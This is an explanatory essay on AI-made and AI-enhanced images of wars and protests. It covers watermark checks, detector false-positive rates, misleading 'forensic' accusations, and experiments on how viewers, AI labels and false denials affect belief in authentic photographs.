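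A match is strong evidence that a company's AI tools made or edited at least part of the picture, but it doesn't show that the scene is invented. In March 2026, people shared a sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, says that a check found SynthID in the picture and that the pilot had only four fingers on each hand. But AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that was otherwise identical, and a video of the same scene, with its location confirmed by satellite images. Somebody had apparently sharpened a real photograph with AI.

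Such enhancement can change what a picture appears to show. SynthID also flagged a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, and the original showed a much smaller fire. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, somebody enhanced a grainy frame from a genuine video. Pretti was holding a phone, but some viewers saw a weapon in the enhanced version. The right response to a match is to look for the unenhanced original and distrust the details until it turns up.

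A check that finds no watermark does not establish whether a picture is authentic. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* states that a missing watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. This claim is too strong, because the same page says that small edits may carry no detectable mark and that repeated alterations can destroy one. OpenAI's checker, by contrast, gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

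A chatbot can also misreport the result of a reliable watermark check. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes tests by the fact-checking site Lead Stories in which Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a conversation. Gemini labelled a real photograph of Schenk as watermarked when it was uploaded after a synthetic image of a robot. If Schenk uploaded the photograph first, Gemini labelled the robot image as free of watermarks. Google fixed the fault in July 2026. Nobody knows how many real pictures Gemini had wrongly labelled as synthetic by then, and a screenshot of such an answer would have looked like any other.

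Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* shows a better way to use these checks. The picture supposedly showed a tribute on the pitch to the children killed in Minab. Full Fact found OpenAI's watermark, then compared the kit and setting with photographs of all five matches Iran's men had played that year and found no match. It also noted that members of Iran's team really had posed with school bags in March, which the watermark check alone could not have shown.

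### How often detectors accuse real photographs

Developers train a detector on many real and synthetic pictures to find statistical traces that generators tend to leave. The detector gives each new picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-made if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer real photographs are wrongly labeled AI-made, but more fakes get through.

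If a detector with a 5% false-positive rate is run on 1,000 authentic protest photographs, it will label about 50 of them AI-made. If 20 synthetic pictures of the same protest are also circulating and the detector catches 12, it will flag 62 pictures in all, and four in five of them will be authentic. People who want to discredit a photograph can also try several tools and post only the result they like. With five tools, each with a 5% false-positive rate, about 226 of the 1,000 photographs would fail at least one if the tools' mistakes were unrelated. Real tools share some of their mistakes, so the number would be lower, but still well above 50.

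Some tools do much worse than 5%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 of them on 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, conventional detectors flagged 11.6% of the genuine photographs, and chatbot-like models built specially for forensic work flagged 17.8%. General-purpose models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, flagged 5.6%. These are some of the individual results:

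| Tool | Genuine photographs flagged | AI pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose) | 1.6% | 60.0% |
| PE-518 (conventional) | 1.7% | 22.8% |
| DDA (conventional) | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| PGC (conventional) | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| FakeVLM (specialised) | 49.5% | 66.5% |

PGC flags genuine photographs almost as often as AI pictures, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that a picture is AI-generated. PE-518 rarely flags real photographs, but mainly because it rarely flags anything.

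General-purpose models could do best here despite what happened with Minab because recognising a synthetic picture and naming the source of a real one are different tasks, and a model can be decent at one and very bad at the other. These models also use information about events. Kimi classified a picture of the burning Hollywood sign as fake partly because the real sign had survived the fire. Such information is less useful for a protest that began last night, and could count against a real picture of something unexpected.

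These rates are probably too favourable for protest pictures. Yu and colleagues chose genuine photographs with a photographer's credit or an editorial or archival record, whereas a bystander's picture may have gone through two messaging apps and a screenshot before anyone tests it. Compression along the way removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a system combining five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 real pictures that it flagged as fake. The misjudged images were markedly more compressed than the rest.

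In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), compressing real images as WebP, a common web format, raised their "fake" scores by 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the version of the detector, while the scores of generated images hardly changed. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of untouched photographs would flag 23% to 29% of the compressed ones. The paper's correction removed most of this shift for real images but also lowered the scores of compressed fakes, making them easier to miss.

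Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, applied chains of up to five kinds of processing to images, including blur, noise and repeated compression. On the hardest processed set, the best ready-made conventional detector ranked a fake as more likely to be synthetic than a real image only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary JPEG compression mostly made these detectors miss fakes, while neural compression, in which one network encodes a picture and another redraws it, mostly made them flag real images as fake. Neural compression was the closest these tests came to AI enhancement, so enhancing a photograph may well raise false positives too, though *REALIS* didn't test that directly.

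Training data can matter as much as compression. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detector design on four different sets of images and tested each version on real pictures, including recent smartphone photographs. One version wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real pictures as synthetic, and another flagged 70.3%. A user who sees only a website's upload page can't tell how its detector was trained.

Commercial services may be better. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.9% for Hive, 5.6% for Sightengine and 6.7% for AI or Not. But the 450 real images in the test were notices, screenshots, receipts and similar documents, so the rates may not hold for a dim photograph of a police line.

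A low score is also weak evidence that a photograph is authentic. Yu and colleagues also tested 20 edited pictures alongside the originals, and in 17 of these pairs, most tools accepted both versions. In one pair, someone had erased two parked vehicles and submitted the edited picture as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 tools distinguished it from the original.

### Accusations that look like forensics

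Some accusers present their own technical analysis, or something like it. When Newsom posted the pictures of sleeping troops, one critic called them AI-generated and covered them in red arrows. Lead Stories found that the critic didn't explain the arrows and that they pointed to unremarkable details.

Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran on March 1, 2026, for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of his pictures, with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the photographs very likely AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of media, thought the heatmaps themselves looked AI-generated. They had a meaningless legend that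 read "Low / High / Map".

Kouchari posted his original files beside the published versions. Both showed the same people in the same positions, but he had heavily edited the published ones. Such editing alone can cause a detector to misjudge a real photograph. Kouchari wrote that "even uploading the raw photos and hundreds of other proofs" would not convince his accusers, and later deleted the post.

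A week later, on March 9, Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square for the *New York Times* after Mojtaba Khamenei was announced as Iran's supreme leader. The same day, an X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called the picture fabricated. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the account's reasons, including a uniform noise texture across the crowd and a "suspiciously consistent flag density". Eyal Yakoby, who posted the synthetic picture of a bloody Tehran street a month later, helped spread the claim. Some accounts also said the photograph dated from 2020, which would have made it a real photograph of another crowd.

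The institute's main evidence was an error level analysis, a real technique in which software saves a JPEG again at a known quality and shows how much each part changes. A part pasted in from another file may change differently. But the institute had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still around the picture. Instagram had compressed the photograph and the screenshot had added further traces, so the coloured result could reveal little about Khamooshi's file. The institute also posted a "normal map", which is used in 3D graphics to simulate light on surfaces. Applied to a flat photograph, it turns changes in brightness into colours but does not detect manipulation. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this sort of display "forensic cosplay".

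The institute's thread drew more than 600,000 views. The *Times* replied two days after publication that Khamooshi had taken the photograph on March 9 and that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior". According to anlen and Alimardani, who cite no survey or count, many people in the Iranian diaspora by then believed the picture was fake.

### How fact-checkers establish where a picture came from

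Fact-checkers handled these disputes without needing a better detector. They looked for the earliest copy, worked out where the photographer had stood, compared other views of the scene and found out who had taken the picture. Anybody can repeat most of this work and see where it might have gone wrong, but they can't do that with a score of 93% from a website.

An early copy is most useful when it contradicts the accusation. If the Guard photographs had come from Afghanistan, a copy from 2021 ought to exist, and ChatGPT had named the archive that should hold it. Failing to find a copy is less conclusive, because search engines miss many pictures. Geolocation can disprove a claim that a picture was taken in another country, as it did for Minab, but it can't date a picture unless something in the scene has changed. A named photographer can supply the original file and the frames taken just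 before and after it. Hana's other pictures of the girl in Gaza made the Iraqi caption untenable.

A second photographer's pictures can also help confirm that a scene is real. Hamid Vakili photographed different victims in Niloofar Square from another position, seconds after Kouchari. This is independent corroboration, according to anlen and Alimardani, and it would be very hard to explain if the scene were invented. But the same agencies, Parspix in Iran and Abaca in France, distributed both men's pictures, and Abaca had also distributed the manipulated pictures from SalamPix. A sceptic could fairly ask for a source outside these agencies, such as a resident's video or a satellite image.

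This work takes time and often needs the cooperation of someone who was there. Kouchari could produce his originals, and the *Times* could name Khamooshi, because both photographers worked openly. The people who photographed blood on the pavement in Shiraz could not safely share their originals or be named, and signed records made by the camera would expose them to some of the same dangers.

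## Experiments on whether viewers accept authentic photographs

Experiments can show how ordinary viewers react to a protest picture that nobody has challenged, because the researchers know which pictures are authentic and decide at random who sees them. Fact-checkers' files can't show these reactions.

### A news photograph from Los Angeles

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 adults in the UK a real article from The Conversation, a news site led by academics, about President Trump's use of the National Guard against protesters in Los Angeles. Some readers saw the article's original photograph, which Caroline Brehman took for the agency EPA. Others saw a synthetic copy that the researchers made with the image generator DALL·E, matching the original's composition and lighting. Some readers of each version also saw a line under the picture,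 either the agency credit or a statement that AI had generated the image.

After reading, people chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter. Only then did the researchers ask them whether the image was AI-generated.

| Picture shown | Readers who called it AI-made | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
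| Synthetic copy, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| Synthetic copy with AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half the readers who saw the uncredited photograph called it AI-made, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Readers said the same about the synthetic copy almost as often, so their answers had practically nothing to do with which picture they had seen. They had to answer yes or no from memory, with no option to say they were unsure.

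The last row suggests that many people were guessing. Almost half of those given a picture labeled underneath as AI-generated said that AI had not generated it. If readers who took in the label or credit answered correctly, and everyone else answered as they would have without it, then only about 11% took in the AI label and about 9% took in the photo credit. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the article on average, so they weren't rushing.

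In this experiment, the credit lowered false suspicion by 4.3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of roughly 700 people. The result is discouraging for photographers, given how much the credit in *The Hindu* helped settle the dispute over the Delhi crowd.

Neither the picture nor the line under it clearly affected newsletter requests. But readers who believed the picture was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than readers who believed it was real, whichever picture they had seen. They also thought the site was less accurate and less trustworthy. One reader who did notice the AI label assumed that AI had written "the whole article, not just the photo".

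Adena and colleagues randomly assigned the pictures but not people's beliefs about them, so their results do not establish that false suspicion of an authentic photograph drives readers away from its publisher. Someone who already distrusts the press may be quicker to suspect its pictures and also less interested in its newsletter. The researchers tried to get around this by using only the differences in belief that the randomly assigned labels had produced. In that analysis, believing the picture was AI-made still lowered people's opinion of the site, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful. The ratings also have a weakness, because people gave them just after being asked about AI, and that question may have made them suspicious when they hadn't been while reading.

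The experiment also used only one picture, one article and one respected publisher. The researchers did not ask readers whether the protests or the deployment had happened. A reader could take the photograph for an AI illustration and still believe the article, so the 47.2% does not measure how many people doubted the events.

General alarm about fakes may help established news organisations. According to Adena and colleagues' summary, the field experiment in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) showed that drawing attention to AI misinformation can increase engagement with news. Worried readers may turn to a publisher they trust, as long as they don't suspect its pictures. A bystander posting from an anonymous account is unlikely to benefit in this way.

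### Telling ability from bias

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, an experiment with 1,800 participants, provides the clearest evidence that people are too ready to suspect AI. Participants judged images drawn from a set of forty political pictures that had circulated on social media. The set was split evenly between synthetic and authentic images, and between images favouring each of the two main American parties. Participants called 58.83% of the images AI-generated, when the correct figure was 50%. They were right about 81.81% of the synthetic images but only 64.14% of the authentic photographs. This tendency to judge images AI-generated more often than they are is called AI attribution bias.

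These participants wrongly suspected about 36% of the authentic photographs, compared with 47% in the Los Angeles experiment. Yet they were biased, while the Los Angeles readers apparently weren't. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, explains how a biased group can make this error less often than an unbiased one.

In signal detection theory, each picture gives the viewer an impression of how artificial it looks. Synthetic images look more artificial on average, but some authentic photographs look more artificial than some synthetic images. The viewer picks a cutoff and calls everything above it AI-made. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of picture, and it measures how well the viewer can tell them apart. The criterion (c) is how far the cutoff lies above or below the midpoint between those averages. A viewer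 with a negative criterion calls pictures AI-made on weak evidence, while one with a positive criterion needs strong evidence.

Let H be the share of synthetic images that viewers call AI-made, and F the share of authentic photographs that they call AI-made. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then:

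d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the political images, H is 0.8181 and F is 0.3586 (1 − 0.6414). The corresponding z values are about 0.91 and −0.36, which give a sensitivity of 1.27 and a criterion of −0.27. These figures come from everyone's pooled answers, so they describe the group and may not fit any one person in it.

Viewers with the same sensitivity but no bias would have judged about 74% of each kind of picture correctly, so they would still have wrongly suspected about 26% of the authentic photographs. Bias therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 36 percentage points, and the rest comes from the difficulty of telling the pictures apart.

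In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users of a website sorted portraits into real and AI-made, and they were right 54% of the time. Pavão made the test deliberately hard by generating several versions of each synthetic portrait and keeping the most convincing. People took about seven seconds per picture on average, and those who took longer did better.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) includes data from 1,667 people, who correctly identified 85.7% of real portraits and 84.7% of synthetic ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people looking at everyday scenes recognised 80% of the real images but only 58% of the synthetic ones. A group that saw more specialised scenes did just as well on real images but recognised only 40% of the synthetic ones.

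| Experiment | Authentic pictures called AI-made | Synthetic pictures called AI-made | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adena and colleagues, no credit or label | 47.2% | 45.8% | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* | 35.9% | 81.8% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| Pavão | 44.2% | 51.8% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 14.3% | 84.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
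| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday scenes | 20.0% | 58.3% | 1.05 | 0.32 |

Only the experiment with political images has a clearly negative criterion. People looking at everyday scenes leaned the other way and accepted too many fakes. AI attribution bias therefore doesn't seem to extend to every kind of picture, though it may be common with the political pictures that matter most here. However, Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues, in *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*, report a tendency to doubt images wrongly, which they call "impostor bias", among people whose accuracy was between 47% and 55%. Their participants also often changed their answers to agree with an algorithm, even when it was wrong. A mistaken detector score could therefore lead a viewer to reject a photograph she had at first accepted.

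Several differences could explain why the Los Angeles readers showed no ability to tell real from synthetic pictures and no bias towards suspicion, while people judging the forty political images showed both. The synthetic copy in Los Angeles closely matched a news photograph. The political fakes came from social media, where many synthetic pictures are easier to spot because they show something outlandish. People sorting pictures into real and fake are looking for signs of AI, whereas the Los Angeles readers had been reading an article and had to recall the picture afterwards. They also saw it on a reputable publisher's site. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, nobody can say which difference mattered most. Researchers could begin to separate them by mixing the Los Angeles photograph and its copy in with the forty political images.

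Results also vary with who takes part. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* describes two experiments with 890 German-speaking people, who saw posts by invented NGOs containing either real photographs or synthetic images. Participants in the first experiment were mostly young and highly educated, and they were good at recognising the synthetic images. In the second, with a sample closer to the general population, the average person struggled to recognise them unless the post carried a label. Accuracy also varied with age in the portrait data, where people in their sixties averaged about 66% correct.

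### What happens as fakes improve

Image generators have advanced since researchers made many of these test pictures, so people would probably find it harder to recognise synthetic images today. Better fakes can also lead viewers to mistake more authentic photographs for synthetic ones. If the sensitivity of the people who judged political images fell from 1.27 to zero and their criterion stayed at −0.27, they would call about 61% of authentic photographs AI-made, up from 36%. Their criterion might also change, though. Viewers who realise that they can't tell the difference may rely on the source instead, which would be sensible if they notice it.

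Laboratory results may also exaggerate everyday suspicion. Half of the political images were synthetic, probably a much larger share than among the news photographs most people see. If viewers kept the same sensitivity and criterion while looking at a feed in which one picture in ten was synthetic, they would call 40% of all pictures AI-made. People who expect fewer fakes would presumably shift their criterion, but nobody knows how far.

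Asking people to look for fake photographs may be enough to make them think they see some. PsyPost reports on a study in *Acta Psychologica* in which participants saw only authentic photographs of faces, and most of them confidently called many of the faces fake. Their answers depended heavily on how attractive and trustworthy the faces seemed, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a portrait of a political prisoner is real.

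People may rely on what a picture shows when researchers ask about something other than its authenticity. Scholz and Weidmann (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving?*, asked participants to estimate the size of protest crowds in social media images, some of which the researchers had altered with AI to make the crowds larger or smaller. Participants gave higher estimates for the enlarged crowds and lower ones for the reduced crowds. This is false acceptance, and it shows that pictures can still change what people believe about a protest. It also suggests that researchers who ask "Is this AI?" measure a doubt that many viewers wouldn't have raised on their own.

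### Which authentic photographs people doubt

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* found that people often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their political views. This problem especially affects movement photographs, because the people a movement most needs to persuade are those whose views its pictures contradict. The number of wrong answers can't show whether these viewers were reasoning dishonestly, because the same mistake could come from reasonable differences in starting beliefs or from merely disliking what a picture implies.

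Unusual subjects may also look artificial. In an experiment with engineering students, De Winter (2025) found evidence that people treat a futuristic design as a sign that AI made the picture, and warned that they might dismiss real but unconventional designs as fake. If viewers treat other strange sights the same way, they will wrongly doubt some photographs of real protests, such as the one with the Pikachu in Antalya. But this is a guess, because the experiment was about product design.

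*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) warns that dramatic synthetic pictures of wars and disasters may lead people to expect suffering to look spectacular, so that they underestimate real events when the authentic pictures look ordinary. This would happen even if everyone accepted those pictures as authentic. The idea is plausible, and researchers could test it by showing people dramatic fakes before a plain photograph of an injured protester.

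The NGO experiments varied how much evidence the images appeared to provide, but this made no difference to how people reacted to the synthetic ones. If the same is true of authentic photographs, a picture that clearly shows an officer striking someone would get no more scrutiny or trust than a general view of the street.

The evidence conflicts on whether teaching people about AI helps. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found that information about generative AI made people less likely to believe news. This is close to Chesney and Citron's warning that public education about deepfakes could help liars. By contrast, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), an experiment with 1,200 Americans, found that short, simple lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage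 points, while their trust in real images held steady.

These findings may both be right, because the effect probably depends on what people learn. A general warning that AI can fake anything gives viewers a reason to doubt every picture but no way to tell which are authentic. Studying examples may help more. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people recognised 42% of synthetic images before studying a few examples and 56% afterwards, and their accuracy on real images also rose, from about 78% to 82%. But among the people who judged the political images, greater knowledge of generative AI was mainly associated with better detection of synthetic ones. Actively open-minded thinking (roughly, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) was associated with better judgments of both real and synthetic images.

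People find an image more credible if they have seen it before, whether it is genuine or AI-generated. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, found this by showing people a mixture of both kinds, then asking them to judge the credibility of those images and some new ones. Psychologists had already found the same effect for written and spoken claims.

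Repetition should make famous photographs of the civil rights movement and the Soweto uprising more credible, because many people have seen them many times. It doesn't help a new picture, such as one a bystander took of an arrest last night. A synthetic picture that thousands of accounts repost also gains credibility through repetition. Even posts that reproduce it to mock it add to this, unless the correction outweighs the effect of seeing the picture again. The experiment didn't test what happens when some of the repetitions come with an accusation that the picture is fake.

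### What AI labels do to true claims

Platforms increasingly label synthetic pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how a picture was made, such as "AI-generated", with labels that warn of harm, such as "Manipulated". Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The experiment included no authentic pictures, so it couldn't show whether labels also reduce belief in true content.

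*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling a synthetic image made people less likely to think it authentic, as intended. It also made them less likely to believe or want to share the post, even when its claim was true. An organisation that illustrates a real case of police violence with a labelled synthetic image might therefore persuade fewer people that the violence happened.

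Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union simulated social media posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or synthetic images. When synthetic images were labeled, people were slightly more likely to reject false claims shown with them (84.9%, up from 82.1%), but also more likely to reject true ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

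Even without labels, these participants judged only 43% of the true claims to be true. The researchers had asked them to identify posts containing false claims, which probably made them more suspicious. The team also couldn't find enough real posts that paired true claims with synthetic images, so it created them by rewriting the captions of false posts to make them accurate.

Two further online experiments conflict with the loss of belief found in the 11,044-person study. *It Works When It Works* reports that AI labels on political images convinced people that humans had been less involved in making them, but had no effect on whether people thought what they saw was true. Differences in the posts or the questions could explain the conflict, since people can accept that AI made a picture of an event and still believe that the event took place. In the NGO experiments, labels lowered the credibility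 of both the message and the organisation among people far from the political centre.

### What labels do to pictures without them

If some synthetic pictures carry labels, viewers may assume that a picture without one is authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with pictures that AI had generated or altered. Most of the posts were political, and some showed protests. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The researchers asked participants whether the event in each picture had really happened.

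Both labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing a label on one picture raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, though the latter could easily have been chance. The experiment was too small to establish that belief rose more for authentic photographs than for unlabelled AI pictures.

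The 11,044-person study also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic images, apparently because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labelled images made people assume that unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made them more sceptical in general. Whether labels increase trust in authentic photographs may depend on which reaction is stronger.

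Labels can be useful even if they cover only some synthetic pictures. Based on the figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels would lower average belief in synthetic pictures if they covered more than about 17% of them, because belief falls by 0.091 for labelled pictures and rises by only 0.019 for the others. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a platform's label, well above that threshold. But even if average belief falls, the fakes that gain credibility are likely to include the most harmful ones, because people who want to deceive others have the strongest reason to avoid labels.

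Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that people who saw labels on synthetic images became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. They may have taken a missing label to mean that somebody had checked the claim. A miscaptioned photograph from another country would carry no AI label, so viewers could make the same mistake about its caption.

### When an authentic photograph gets the wrong label

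A false AI label on an authentic photograph can convince people that AI made it. *It Works When It Works* found that labels reduced how much human involvement people saw in an image, whether or not AI had made it. The experiment found no effect on whether people thought the content was true. However, a photograph of a protest is often the main evidence that the event happened, and a viewer who accepts that AI made the picture loses that evidence, even if she doesn't immediately change her mind about the event.

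Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group of participants correct labels and another group labels that were wrong on a third of the posts, so that some human-made images carried an AI label and some synthetic ones carried none. The researchers had expected the wrong labels to do harm, but the two groups judged true claims with human-made images about equally well, which counts against the simplest version of that worry.

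This result is weak reassurance, though, because the comparison included all six true posts with human-made images that each participant saw, and only two of them had a wrong label. If a false label lowered belief in a photograph by six percentage points, the average would fall by only two. The same design did detect an effect when synthetic images lacked their labels, but it could have missed a smaller effect on authentic photographs.

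The same team held discussions with 18 people. About half thought unlabelled synthetic images were more worrying than false labels on human-made ones. A few argued that a false label is easy to correct because other pictures of the same event will exist. One participant pointed out that this doesn't help when only one image supports the claim, as with many bystanders' pictures. Another group agreed that false labels on historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

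The correct label can be hard to determine. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a picture of the activist Greta Thunberg in which someone had changed the words on her sign from "Free Palestine" to an obscene slogan against Israel. The researchers acknowledged that this might be ordinary photo editing, in which case "AI-generated" would be the wrong label and "Misleading" a better one. Thunberg had held up a sign, so even their question about whether the event had happened was hard to answer with yes or no.

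LeeYouk built a system that lets creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. In a trial with 15 viewers, people used this information, but those who approved of the disclosure didn't always trust what the picture showed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its "Made with AI" label to the less specific "AI Info" after users complained that Meta had wrongly labelled their pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues question how much people can learn from the new wording about the use of AI.

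## Experiments on whether calling a true recording fake works

In Adena and colleagues' experiment, nearly half the readers who saw the uncredited news photograph thought it was synthetic, although nobody had challenged it. An official who calls a photograph fake therefore adds to existing doubt. Researchers have begun to measure the effect of such accusations, but mostly by studying politicians who deny embarrassing reports about themselves.

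### Five experiments with American politicians

In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012" and calling for patience. The remark gives listeners a reason to put off believing any of the photographs, though it doesn't identify a fake one. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used it as one model for the false denials they tested on 15,287 American adults.

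Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read a text report, but in two of the five experiments about half watched a video instead. They then saw either no response from the politician or a denial the researchers had invented. One denial appealed to uncertainty by saying that it is hard to know what is true these days. The other was meant to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents.

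When the story was reported in text, both denials raised support for the politician compared with silence. Across four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to supporters by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, versus 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. That is a large gain from one short statement, but people read it straight after the story and saw no rebuttal.

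The rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 even among people from the other party, although Chesney and Citron had expected denials to help mainly with people who already wanted to believe the liar. On average, the opponents still refused their support, but no longer strongly.

The evidence that people believed the denials is weaker. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief in the story. The last one used a more direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and to 35% after the appeal to supporters. The results on belief matter more for photographs of a movement than the results on the politician's popularity, because a protester needs viewers to believe that a beating happened, whatever they think of the police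 chief.

Another experiment, with 2,996 people and text reports only, compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the flat denial, though the latter difference could easily be chance. Lying therefore won more support than apologizing, but it may have worked just as well before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that flat denials might themselves work better now that people know about fakes. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

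Denials were less effective against video, and in February 2021 neither kind clearly helped a politician when participants had watched the remark. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, the rallying denial raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while the appeal to uncertainty again made no clear difference. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The country had also just held an election, which may have made people more willing to defend their own side.

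Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording of the denials. The politician only had to say that a text report was untrue, but to deny a video he had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim.

General trust in the media did not fall in any of the experiments that compared a denial with silence. It had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after the apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters had been right.

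The supplement to *The Liar's Dividend* describes a test in which some participants read the politician's appeal to uncertainty, followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician had made the comments. Compared with support among participants who saw no denial, support was 0.08 standard deviations higher with the appeal alone and 0.01 standard deviations lower when the fact-check followed it.

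This result is some evidence against Alimardani and Rigot's view that an accusation of fakery succeeds even after someone disproves it. But the test was easy for the fact-checkers, because the original gain was barely distinguishable from chance and the correction came at once. No group saw the fact-check without the denial, so the fact-check may have hurt the politician by itself and hidden some doubt that the denial left.

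### Two slurred speeches

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that denials fail against video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited in Germany and mostly students, a real clip of an American politician slurring words and pausing during a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, and then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

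Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Phelan's video manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey's video manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

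The false claim made both politicians look like better leaders and both videos look more suspicious. People who had just read Phelan's apology were still undecided, on average, about whether his video was genuine (4.09). They may have read carelessly, or they may have had doubts about the clip that the apology didn't remove.

Grohmann and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in leadership ratings came from doubt about the video. People who read the deepfake claim rated the video 0.94 points closer to "manipulated", and each point of suspicion was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2, so doubt about the video accounts for only about a sixth of the total gain of 1.22. This estimate is uncertain, because people who had come to like the politician may have been more willing to believe the claim.

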